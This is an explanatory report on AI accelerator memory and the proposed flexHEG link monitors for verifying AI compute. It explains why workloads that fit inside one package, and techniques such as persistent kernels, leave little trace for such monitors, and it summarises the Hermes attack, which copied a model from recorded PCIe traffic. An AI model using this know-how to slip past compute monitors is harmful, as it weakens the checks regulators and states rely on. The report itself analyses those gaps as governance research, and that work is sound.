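# AI workloads that run inside a single accelerator and what a monitor on its links can see of them

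## The accelerator, its memory and the proposed link monitor

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google has tensor processing units (TPUs), and AMD, Amazon, Intel and Huawei design competing chips. Companies that develop the largest AI systems buy accelerators by the thousand and wire them together in data centres. Researchers who study AI regulation have settled on accelerators as a natural place to check what developers are doing, because a large system needs many of them and few firms can make them.

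Some of these researchers want to put a small trusted processor on the links that carry data into and out of each accelerator. The idea clearly makes sense for a very large training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data that a device on the links would detect. But many useful workloads fit on one accelerator. Once the operator has loaded such a workload, nearly all of its data stays inside the sealed unit that holds the chip and its memory, and very little crosses the links. How much harm could someone do with a single accelerator running such a workload, and what could others still learn from a monitor on its links?

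### Models, weights and tokens

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference means running a finished model. Given the tokens of a prompt, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

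Training produces the weights. Many thousands of times, the developer runs the model on text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, normally on much less data, to give it a new skill or change its behaviour. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run or fine-tune them on their own hardware.

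Nearly all of this arithmetic, in both training and inference, consists of multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. A model that writes recipes and a model that writes malware perform the same kinds of operation in much the same order. Engineers measure the total in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

### The package and its links

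The accelerator does the multiplication on pieces of silicon called compute dies. A die can hold only tens of megabytes of data at a time, while a mid-sized model has tens of gigabytes of weights. Manufacturers therefore mount stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the dies, and the dies fetch the data for each step of the calculation from it. The dies and HBM form one sealed unit, called the package. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has 80 GB of HBM in its package, and newer accelerators have up to several times as much.

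The host link connects the package to the server's CPU, the general-purpose processor that starts programs and sends work to the accelerator. It is usually PCIe, the standard that also connects graphics cards to desktop computers. The interconnect joins accelerators to one another. Within a server or rack, it is often NVLink, Nvidia's own fast link. Between racks, the data goes through network cards and cables.

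These routes differ greatly in speed. An H100 moves about 3 TB/s between the dies and HBM, 900 GB/s over NVLink, and 128 GB/s over PCIe (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). The NVLink and PCIe figures count both directions, so incoming data gets half of each.

To produce one token for one user, an accelerator's dies have to read practically all the weights of a conventional model once. For a model with 60 GB of weights, this takes about 20 milliseconds from HBM, about 130 milliseconds over NVLink and nearly a second over PCIe. Even an operator with nothing to hide will want everything in HBM because the alternatives are so much slower. So the workloads that leave the least trace on the links are ordinary, well-run ones that happen to fit in HBM, rather than ones designed to escape notice.

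Workloads that do not fit in one accelerator's memory must be split across several. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 H100s, and Petrie and Aarne note that the company divided the work according to the speed and delay of the network connecting the chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model over 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 with about half the NVLink speed. In runs like these the accelerators exchange partial results at every step, so a monitor on the interconnect would have had weeks of heavy traffic to examine.

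Traffic in a modern rack takes several separate routes. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 of its Blackwell accelerators. NVLink connects each accelerator to switches in the same rack, through which it can reach any of the others. Network cards connect the rack to other racks over a "backend" network. A separate "frontend" network reaches the internet and the storage where developers keep copies of their weights, and another network lets staff monitor the machines. A device on one of these routes cannot directly observe traffic on the others.

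### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed plan for a trusted processor of this kind is a three-part report from April 2025 on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), addresses a problem of trust between states. Rival governments might accept limits on AI development if each could verify that the others were keeping to them. But an inspection thorough enough to convince anyone would also expose military and commercial secrets, and it is hard to think of an inspectorate that every major power would let in. Under the proposal, the hardware would act as the trusted third party. A device attached to each accelerator would examine the detailed data on the spot and release only a signed, general statement, for instance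 that a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP to train.

The guarantee processor does the examining. It is a general-purpose processor with an open-source design, much simpler than the accelerator it monitors, so that outsiders who trust neither the manufacturer nor the owner can audit it. It collects measurements, checks them against the agreed rules and signs a certificate if the workload passes. The parties could also configure it to enforce the rules by stopping the accelerator from running a forbidden workload. The authority to set those rules could rest with the chip's owner alone or, at the other extreme, with a quorum of states. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor might block the accelerator unless its operator installs a firmware update about every three months, which would prevent anyone from simply ignoring a new rule.

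None of this helps if the owner can open the case and cut a wire, so the accelerator and the guarantee processor sit inside a secure enclosure, a physical shell around both. A tamper-evident enclosure records that somebody has broken in, which is enough where inspectors visit and the penalty can come afterwards. A tamper-responsive enclosure immediately erases the secret keys that sign certificates and, in the stricter versions, destroys the accelerator, perhaps by a surge of voltage or by igniting a reactive coating on the chip. States would need the stricter kind if they feared that a rival might one day break a treaty openly and keep using its chips. Petrie and Aarne think that a national government could probably defeat the best enclosures available now.

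The remaining component, the interlock, is the most important one for workloads on a single accelerator. It sits directly on the accelerator's data path and lets the guarantee processor observe or control the traffic. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), described an "accelerator interlock" in which instructions would have to pass through the trusted processor before the accelerator could load them. The 2025 version also covers data.

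A guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path can treat the accelerator as a black box and monitor its inputs and outputs, without relying on the accelerator's own reports. An interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can decrypt it. The guarantee processors can then identify exactly which chips are working together and add up the operations behind a result.

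Petrie and Aarne want to monitor the traffic between chips because "each accelerator in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications". This is a good reason to monitor the links of a large distributed workload. Ten thousand accelerators in one training run may look much like ten thousand answering separate customers when each chip is viewed alone, but the pattern of data between them reveals the training run. A workload on one accelerator has no such pattern, so all that remains is a chip that may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications. The rest of the evidence is needed to judge whether this gap in the interlock's coverage is harmless or serious.

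Petrie and colleagues list among the proposal's limitations that flexHEG devices could only govern the frontier of AI, meaning the largest and most capable systems. They would therefore miss dangerous activity outside the frontier.

### Where an interlock can sit

How much an interlock observes depends on where it goes. Petrie and Aarne give four positions:

1. on the accelerator die itself, as a block of circuitry that the chip's designer includes;
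2. on a chiplet, a small separate die next to the accelerator die;
3. within the HBM, as part of the memory stacks;
4. in a separate component that works as a network relay or switch.

An interlock in the memory stacks would lie on the busiest path, the one between the dies and HBM. An interlock on the die or on a neighbouring chiplet could lie on that path too, but not every interlock inside the package would. Circuitry at the edge of the die that handled only PCIe traffic would receive no more of the HBM traffic than a box outside the package. The separate relay or switch is always outside the package. An interlock there is a link monitor, and data that moves only between the dies and HBM never reaches it.

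One reason to put an interlock outside the package is the volume of data inside it. An interlock there has to keep up with 3 TB/s without slowing the memory down, in a space where designers have no room to spare. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power it would take to encrypt all the traffic, assuming about 75 operations per byte and an H100 capacity of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations a second. Encrypting all HBM traffic would take the equivalent of about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. As a rough guess, they suggest developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances and 5% where a regulation demands it. Computing power and cost are not the same thing, but the comparison suggests why HBM is a difficult place for an interlock. An interlock that only read the data, without encrypting it,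 would be cheaper to build.

The other reason, and probably the more important one, is time. Only the manufacturer can put something on the die, and Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the changes to all the leading designs would take one to four years. The older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work in earnest. Adding a component to existing machines avoids most of this wait.

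Petrie and Aarne favour the network card. It already sits between the server and the network, and modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware that can handle up to 800 gigabits (100 GB) a second. As a precedent, Amazon puts its own network cards into its NVL72 racks, and its Nitro system uses such cards as a security barrier between its cloud customers. An outside team could modify or replace the card without a new accelerator design, though the team would still need cooperation from whoever runs the data centre. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could follow within two to four years if the integration goes smoothly.

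The version that could arrive soonest, the network card, is also among the farthest from the memory. It would miss a little more than the traffic between the dies and HBM. The card does not lie on the NVLink connections, so it would not register data that up to 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack exchanged with one another. It would also miss weights that the operator loaded from a drive inside the same server. More monitors, on NVLink and on the host link, could cover both of those gaps, but not the traffic inside the package, because no link carries it.

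The guarantee processor need not rely on the interlock alone. Petrie and Aarne discuss other sources of information, including power consumption, the accelerator's own performance counters and direct reads of HBM, and a complete flexHEG device might combine several. These sources have different weaknesses. Some require trust in what the accelerator or the server reports, and the interlock was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

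### What exists so far

By December 2026, no public account of a working interlock had turned up, either on a network card or inside a package. A company or government could have built one without disclosing it.

The 2024 memo expected that a consolidated research effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne aimed for a design ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. The one existing flexHEG prototype they mention takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator and does not sit on the data path. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) repeats an early estimate that prototypes would need around 18 months of concerted work. There is no public evidence that a project of the necessary size has run for that long. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious attempt by a third party would need a budget of between $10 million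 and $100 million.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review by Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, gives a similar assessment. He rated 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He put on-chip metering of computation, the category in which he discusses flexHEG, at "requires R&D", the second-lowest grade, which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He also points out that nobody has published how much performance an accelerator loses when all of its input and output has to pass through a guarantee processor. Large-scale deployment in 2027 now looks very unlikely.

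Related technologies have developed faster, but they do a different job. The firms Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on software that uses protected areas of ordinary processors to sign a record of the programs and data that a developer loads. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) described a program that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. This requires about 72 times as much computation per GPU as ordinary inference. Such a proof covers only a reply that the operator has chosen to vouch for, not the accelerator's other work. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey of such tools posted the following month, David (in Somerville) (2026), who stresses that he is not an expert, judged that they "aren't ready to deploy today".

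Even a successful prototype would leave most accelerators uncovered for a long time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the full mechanism would come mainly with new chips. Owners might retrofit parts of it to some existing machines, but older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

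## How much memory a workload needs, and what fits

A link monitor can miss a workload only if the workload's weights and working data fit inside one package. The largest model it can miss therefore depends on how many gigabytes of HBM the package contains and how many the workload uses. Since 2022, the HBM in a package has increased several-fold, and operators can now store the same model in about a quarter of the space, so larger models fit in one package.

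### Memory in one package

In 2022 the H100 had 80 GB of memory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists the memory of the nine Nvidia GPUs used in its experiments, including an H100 variant with 94 GB, the H200 with 141 GB and the B200 with 192 GB. The B300 generation has 288 GB, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025). Nvidia gives the same capacity for Rubin, its newest accelerator, which is now in full production and uses a newer, faster type of memory.

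AMD has gone further, raising the memory in one package from 288 GB in the MI355X to a stated 432 GB, in 12 stacks, in its successor, the MI455X. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that chief executive Lisa Su told analysts in November that AMD had started shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter.

Google's newest generally available chip is the Ironwood TPU, which has 192 GB of memory, according to a November 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. Two successors, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, were still "coming soon". Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* says the 8t has 12.5% more memory than Ironwood, or 216 GB, and Google Cloud gives 288 GB for the 8i.

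| Accelerator | HBM in one package | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | in use since 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | in use |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | in use |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 192 GB | generally available |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | announced |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | in use |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | in use |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | announced |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | shipping |
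| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | shipping in volume |
| AMD MI430X | 432 GB | expected in 2027 |

Some advertised memory figures cover more than one package. Nvidia lists 576 GB for its Vera Rubin "superchip", which combines a CPU with two Rubin GPUs that have 288 GB each. Anything a GPU fetches from the other GPU or from the CPU's memory, which can be as large as 1.5 TB, has to cross a link.

For now, large companies have most of the largest packages. AMD designed the MI455X specifically for Helios, a rack of 72 accelerators, and Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as early customers. A regulator could easily find any of these firms. But Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power to others, and Su expected server makers such as Dell and Lenovo to begin shipping their own Helios systems in the fourth quarter.

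The MI455X's compute dies can read its larger memory fast enough to make the extra capacity useful. At 23.3 TB/s, they can go through all 432 GB in about 19 milliseconds, less time than the H100 needs for its 80 GB. A conventional model that filled that memory could still produce up to about 50 tokens a second for a single user.

Manufacturers add this memory so that data can stay in the package. AMD says the MI455X's capacity lets larger models and their working data "remain resident in local memory", and Google Cloud makes a similar claim for the TPU 8i. As a side effect, a link monitor can observe less with each new generation.

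### Weights and number formats

The weights usually take up the most memory. Their size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Most developers train their models with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB for its weights.

An operator can shrink this by quantization, which rounds the weights to numbers with fewer bits. At 8 bits the same model takes 70 GB. At 4 bits it takes slightly more than 35 GB because of how the formats work.

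Four bits can form only 16 patterns. In the most common 4-bit floating-point format, these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or a minus sign. Weights are much smaller than 6 and vary in size from one part of the model to another, so the software divides them into short blocks and stores a scale for each block. Suppose the scale is 0.02 and a weight in the block is 0.053. Dividing the weight by the scale gives 2.65. The nearest available number is 3, so the accelerator will treat the weight as 3 × 0.02, or 0.06.

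The scales also take up memory. In MXFP4, an open format that AMD's accelerators support, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 weights share a scale, and the average is about 4.5 bits. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes, or about 4.3 bits, per parameter for a typical 4-bit model. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 38 GB.

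Compact number formats save memory, and recent accelerators also calculate much faster with them. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with its 4-bit format in training, almost nine times as many. Even an operator with memory to spare therefore has a good reason to use a compact format wherever the model's accuracy allows.

Rounding to 8 bits generally changes a large model's test scores very little. Rounding to 4 bits lowers them more, by an amount that varies with the model, the task and the rounding method. Scores tend to drop more for small models than for large ones. Epoch AI treats 4 bits as a common choice for running models on gaming cards, and warns that more extreme quantization tends to reduce output quality significantly. Its comparison of small open models with the frontier doesn't show how much 4-bit rounding lowers scores, because it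 combines a 4-bit memory limit with benchmark scores from several other sources and doesn't correct them for rounding.

Developers can also avoid most of the problem by preparing a model for the compact format during training. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights already in MXFP4. This 4-bit version is the one OpenAI intended people to run, so there is no better 16-bit original.

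### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their weights for each token. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 31 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

This saves arithmetic but normally not memory. The router may choose different experts for each token and in each layer, so all of them normally have to be in the accelerator's memory. At 16 bits, the active parameters of Qwen3 30B-A3B would take about 6 GB, and the full set takes 62 GB. Epoch AI likewise counts a model as fitting only if all its weights fit. Operators can keep some experts in the server's main memory and fetch them when needed, but then those weights have to travel over the host link.

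Mixture-of-experts models suit the newest accelerator packages. They need a lot of memory, but the accelerator reads only a small part of it for each token, so a large one can run quickly on a single accelerator if all of it fits.

### The KV cache

A running model must also store data about the text it is working on. To predict the next token, the model compares the current position with every earlier token in the conversation. In each layer, it turns each token into a set of "keys", which it uses for the comparison, and a set of "values", which carry the information it takes from that token. The keys and values don't change once calculated, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recalculating them for every new token.

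The model makes several such comparisons in parallel in each layer. The parts that do this are called heads, and the number of values in each key is the head dimension. The size of the cache follows directly:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The key-value cache stores a key and a value for each token, in every layer and for every key-value head. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, the cache needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. An English novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, so its cache would take up about 43 GB, more than the model's weights at 4 bits.

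Memory use depends heavily on the model's design. This version of Llama 3 has 64 attention heads, but every eight of them share one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, each token would take 2.6 MB, and the same novel would need about 340 GB.

Unlike the weights, the cache takes up more memory as use grows. One copy of the weights can serve any number of users at once, but each conversation needs its own cache, which grows with every token the user or the model adds. Conversations are also getting longer. Epoch AI found that the average output length of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, was growing about fivefold a year, and noted that some averaged 20,000 tokens.

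### A worked example

For example, a 70-billion-parameter model with the Llama 3 architecture might run at 16 bits on an accelerator with 192 GB of memory and serve 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

| Item | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| KV cache | 100 × 1,000 × 0.33 MB | 33 GB |
| Total | | 173 GB |
| Left over | 192 − 173 | 19 GB |

The remaining 19 GB has to hold everything else. Epoch AI allows about 2 GB for the software that runs the accelerator and for the gaps it leaves between blocks of data. The model also needs space for activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next. Inference usually needs only a modest amount, because the software can reuse the space as soon as the next layer has finished with it. The example therefore fits in a B200 or an Ironwood with some room left, and no data has to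 be stored elsewhere while the model runs.

It also fits in a 2022 H100 if the operator quantizes the weights to 4 bits. The weights then take 38 GB, the cache 33 GB and overhead 2 GB, for a total of about 73 GB. A single H200, with 141 GB, can hold the 16-bit weights, but the remaining 1 GB is too little to do anything useful with them.

If each conversation reached 20,000 tokens, it would take about 6.6 GB, and the 192 GB accelerator would have room for seven of them instead of 100. A company with thousands of customers would have to spread the conversations over many accelerators or move some of the caches to the server's main memory. An individual or small group running the same model privately, which may be the kind of user a regulator worries about most, doesn't have this difficulty, because a handful of conversations needs much less memory than a commercial service does.

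Epoch AI's budget for gaming cards, which have much less memory than data-centre accelerators, provides a check on these figures. For a card with 24 GB, Epoch allowed for 27 billion parameters at 4 bits, about 7 GB of cache for 8,000 tokens, and the 2 GB of overhead. For a 32 GB card, it arrived at about 40 billion parameters. The cache allowance is generous, since a model with the layout of Llama 3 70B would need only about 1.3 GB for 8,000 tokens at the 8-bit precision Epoch assumed. Models like this one, whose attention heads share keys and values, can therefore be somewhat larger than Epoch's limits and still fit.

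### What training adds

Training a model takes several times as much memory per parameter as running it. For each weight, the accelerator calculates a gradient, a number that describes how the prediction error would change if the weight were slightly larger. A procedure called an optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. Most language model developers have used the optimizer Adam or a close variant.

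A single gradient can be erratic, so Adam keeps a running average of the gradient for every weight. It also keeps a running average of the gradient's square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second so that large or noisy gradients don't cause correspondingly large steps. Both averages have to stay in memory for the whole run.

In the usual arrangement, called mixed precision, the accelerator does the heavy arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeps the optimizer's records at 32 bits:

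| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits, for the arithmetic | 2 |
| Gradients at 16 bits | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights at 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient at 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of its square at 32 bits | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Developers keep the second copy of the weights, in 32-bit format, because a single training step changes a weight only very slightly. In the 16-bit format that most developers use, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so if a step adds 0.0001 to a weight of 0.5, the result rounds back to 0.5 and the change is lost. At 32 bits, these small changes accumulate.

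These 16 bytes don't include the activations, which take up a lot of memory in training. The accelerator has to keep many of them until it has calculated the gradients, and their number grows with the amount of text in each step. Developers can discard most of them and recalculate them later, which adds roughly a third to the arithmetic.

Compact formats help much less here than in inference. If the accelerator uses 8-bit weights for its arithmetic, the total falls only from 16 bytes to 15, because the master copy and the two averages stay the same size. Storing both of Adam's averages at 8 bits instead brings the total down to 10. A developer could go as low as 6 by also giving up the master copy, at some risk to the quality or stability of the run.

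Full training of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 1,120 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, before activations, which would nearly fill four Rubin accelerators. The same model can run in one package without using the interconnect, but full training at the usual precision produces traffic that a link monitor can detect. Low-rank fine-tuning avoids most of this memory use because the optimizer stores state only for the small added matrices.

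### The largest models that fit

Dividing the memory in the package by the bytes per parameter gives an upper limit on model size for each use. The figures below are in billions of parameters and leave no memory for the cache, activations or other overheads.

| HBM in the package | Running at 16 bits | Running at 8 bits | Running at 4 bits | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 40 | 80 | 160 | 5 |
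| 141 GB | 70 | 141 | 282 | 9 |
| 192 GB | 96 | 192 | 384 | 12 |
| 288 GB | 144 | 288 | 576 | 18 |
| 432 GB | 216 | 432 | 864 | 27 |

The practical limits are lower. With Epoch's 0.54 bytes per parameter and its allowances for the cache and overhead, the 4-bit limit falls from 160 to about 130 billion parameters for an 80 GB package, and from 576 to about 515 billion for a 288 GB one. A very large model or a service with many users would probably need a bigger cache than Epoch allowed for.

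Even so, an accelerator with 288 GB can run a model about 30 times as large as the largest one it can fully train at the usual precision. The training column covers only memory, so it doesn't show whether one accelerator could finish training an 18-billion-parameter model in a useful period.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to eight open-weight models from 2025 and 2026. The parameter counts for the first six come from Epoch AI, and those for the last two come from NVIDIA. Sizes are in gigabytes and cover only the weights. The 4-bit sizes are calculated at 0.54 bytes per parameter. Published files can differ somewhat in size, particularly when the developer releases the weights in a compact format, as with gpt-oss.

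| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Smallest package that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI) | 22 billion | 44 | 22 | 12 | 80 GB at 16 bits |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 24 billion | 48 | 24 | 13 | 80 GB at 16 bits |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 27 billion | 54 | 27 | 15 | 80 GB at 16 bits |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 31 billion | 62 | 31 | 17 | 80 GB at 16 bits |
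| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | 32 billion | 64 | 32 | 17 | 80 GB at 16 bits |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 33 billion | 66 | 33 | 18 | 80 GB at 16 bits |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 470 | 235 | 127 | 141 GB at 4 bits, 288 GB at 8 bits |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion | 2,000 | 1,000 | 540 | none |

Six of the eight open-weight models Epoch AI selected fit in an H100 without quantization. They aren't a representative sample of open-weight models, because Epoch was looking for ones small enough for a gaming card. Still, models in this class, which Epoch found to trail the frontier by about 6 to 12 months on standard tests in 2025, never needed a recent accelerator to run without using the links.

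Newer accelerators have enough memory to hold larger models. Qwen3 235B at 4 bits does not fit in a single H100, but it fits in an H200 with about 14 GB to spare. At 8 bits, it fits in a Rubin or an MI355X with 53 GB left for conversations. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which took thousands of older accelerators to train, needs about 219 GB at 4 bits and can run on any single accelerator with 288 GB. At 8 bits, it fits in an MI455X with less than 30 GB left over.

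Kimi K2.5 is still too large. To fit its trillion parameters into 432 GB, an operator would have to use fewer than 3.5 bits per parameter, a range where Epoch warns of a significant loss of quality, and would have no memory left for the cache. But two packages are enough. The two GPUs of a Vera Rubin superchip have 576 GB in total, which leaves 36 GB after the 4-bit weights. Splitting the model this way makes the GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token, and that traffic would register on an NVLink monitor but not on one at the network card.

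## What crosses the links while a model runs

A model that fits in one package does not use the interconnect, so a monitor on NVLink would record nothing from it. The host link still carries the weights into the package, and the server's CPU then uses that link to pass on prompts, start the calculations and collect the answers.

The approximate amounts of data below are for the worked example, a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, running on an accelerator with 192 GB of memory and serving 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. Suppose for now that a link monitor sits at the accelerator's PCIe connection and that the operator doesn't encrypt the link. A monitor in the network card, which Petrie and Aarne favour, would miss most of the traffic described below, because the CPU and the accelerator are in the same server and exchange it without using the network.

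### From power-on to the first prompt

Firmware crosses the link first. On Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, a small security processor inside the accelerator starts on its own. The driver, the CPU software that controls the accelerator, then puts more firmware in the server's memory. The accelerator copies it across the link, checks Nvidia's signature and runs it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced this sequence together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) from patents, the published parts of Nvidia's driver and their own experiments. Nvidia typically distributes the firmware with its drivers, so a monitor could compare what it records with a public copy.

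The CPU next sends the kernels, or accelerator programs, that the model needs. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and another might compare a token with the earlier ones. Kernels normally take up far less space than the weights.

Then the 140 GB of weights cross the link. PCIe can carry at most 64 GB/s into the accelerator, so the load takes at least 2.2 seconds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured 51.6 GB/s on a B200, and at that rate the load would take 2.7 seconds. Many real loads take longer because the drive or network storage can't supply the data that fast. The load is a long transfer in one direction, unlike any other traffic in this example.

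Finally, the software reserves most of the remaining HBM for the KV cache. This produces almost no traffic on the links, because the cache starts empty and the accelerator fills it with data it calculates itself.

### Prompts in, tokens out

The CPU converts each prompt into token numbers, which are positions in the model's vocabulary, and usually sends each number as a 4-byte integer, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens is 4 KB. Inside the package, the accelerator turns it into 328 MB of KV cache, about 80,000 times as much data.

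The accelerator then generates the replies in steps, each adding one token to every conversation. At 30 steps a second, 100 conversations produce 3,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes each, that is 12 KB/s, or about 1 GB a day, which the link could carry in under 0.02 seconds.

To produce those tokens, the dies read the 140 GB of weights and the 33 GB of cache 30 times a second, or about 5 TB/s. About 430 million bytes move between the dies and HBM for every byte of output that leaves the package.

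The volume of traffic on the link is a poor measure of how much computation the accelerator has done. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so the example model performs about 140 billion FLOP for each 4-byte token. A model with 8 billion parameters generating tokens at the same rate would send the same 12 KB/s while doing about a ninth of the arithmetic. An accelerator multiplying random matrices all day would be fully occupied without sending any traffic.

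A monitor could do better if the model were known. It could count the output tokens and multiply by 140 billion to get a fair estimate of the FLOP spent on generating them. This works only if every token goes back to the CPU. If the operator's software writes ten drafts of each reply and picks the best one on the accelerator, nine drafts never cross the link, and the estimate is too low by a factor of about ten.

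### The commands that start each calculation

By volume, a monitor records one burst of weights and then almost nothing. Asad and Grunseid also found that almost nothing crosses the link in each step when the weights and cache stay in the accelerator's memory. But the CPU still has to send the accelerator many small commands.

Gu and colleagues describe how Nvidia's driver normally submits a command for a memory operation. The driver writes the command into a buffer in the server's memory, adds the buffer's address to a circular list and triggers a signal called a doorbell. The accelerator fetches the command over the link, carries it out and increases a counter, which the driver checks repeatedly to detect when the work is done. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its accelerators, uses the same kinds of structure to start kernels. Each submission therefore causes several tiny transfers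 over the link at particular moments.

To measure the overhead of these submissions, Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model with 36 layers. It performs five matrix multiplications per layer and one more at the end, so the CPU must start 181 kernels in each step. On the same pattern, an 80-layer model like the example would need 401, or about 12,000 a second at 30 steps a second. Real models also need other kernels, so the number could be higher. A monitor should easily detect thousands of commands a second in a pattern that repeats with every step.

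Operators have good reason to reduce the number of kernel launches, because the accelerator may sit idle while it waits for the CPU. They usually use a CUDA graph, which lets the CPU record a sequence of launches once and then send a single command to replay it. In the test program, one replay replaced all 181 launches.

Serving software, which manages users' requests, doesn't always achieve this. The open-source program vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, where the model compares tokens with one another. Asad and Grunseid calculated from the slowdown under encryption that a 9-billion-parameter model run this way still took about 185 submissions per step, which matched the number of pieces in the graph. In other tests, they used another serving program, SGLang, with the whole generation step in one graph. That would reduce the example model's launches from 12,000 a second to 30.

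Even with full graphs, mainstream serving software would still have to return to the CPU after every step to update the list of active conversations, assign cache space and start the next graph, as Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blink*. A monitor would therefore record traffic at regular intervals, 30 times a second. If each step sent 400 bytes of output, at 4 bytes per conversation, an observer could infer that there were 100 conversations without reading them.

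Blink also removes this regular exchange with the CPU at each step. It uses a persistent kernel, a program that the CPU starts once and that keeps running on the accelerator. The kernel adds and removes conversations, manages the cache and begins each step without waiting for the CPU. A programmable network card writes the prompts directly into the accelerator's memory. Once the system is running, the main traffic left is the prompts, the replies and a little signalling between the card and the accelerator. A monitor at the accelerator's PCIe connection could still record this traffic, but one next to the CPU might not, because the data can bypass the CPU.

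Siavashi and colleagues built Blink to make inference faster and less sensitive to other programs on the same CPU. In their tests, it generated up to 2.1 times as many tokens a second as three leading serving systems and used up to 48.6% less energy per token. If similar results hold in commercial use, operators will adopt persistent kernels for the speed and energy savings, and a regulator couldn't treat an absence of commands as suspicious. For now, most serving software still involves the CPU in every step, and a host-link monitor can count those steps.

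### What the code and the text reveal

A monitor that can read the traffic could reveal much more than one that only measures it. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) put a commercial PCIe analyser between a CPU and a graphics card and tried to copy the model that the card was running.

The researchers first ran models they already knew and built a database of which kernels belonged to which type of layer. They then recorded the packets sent while an unfamiliar model classified a single image. Only 1–2% of the packets were useful. After putting these in order and matching the kernels with the database, they recovered the whole model, including its weights, in 5 to 17 minutes. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

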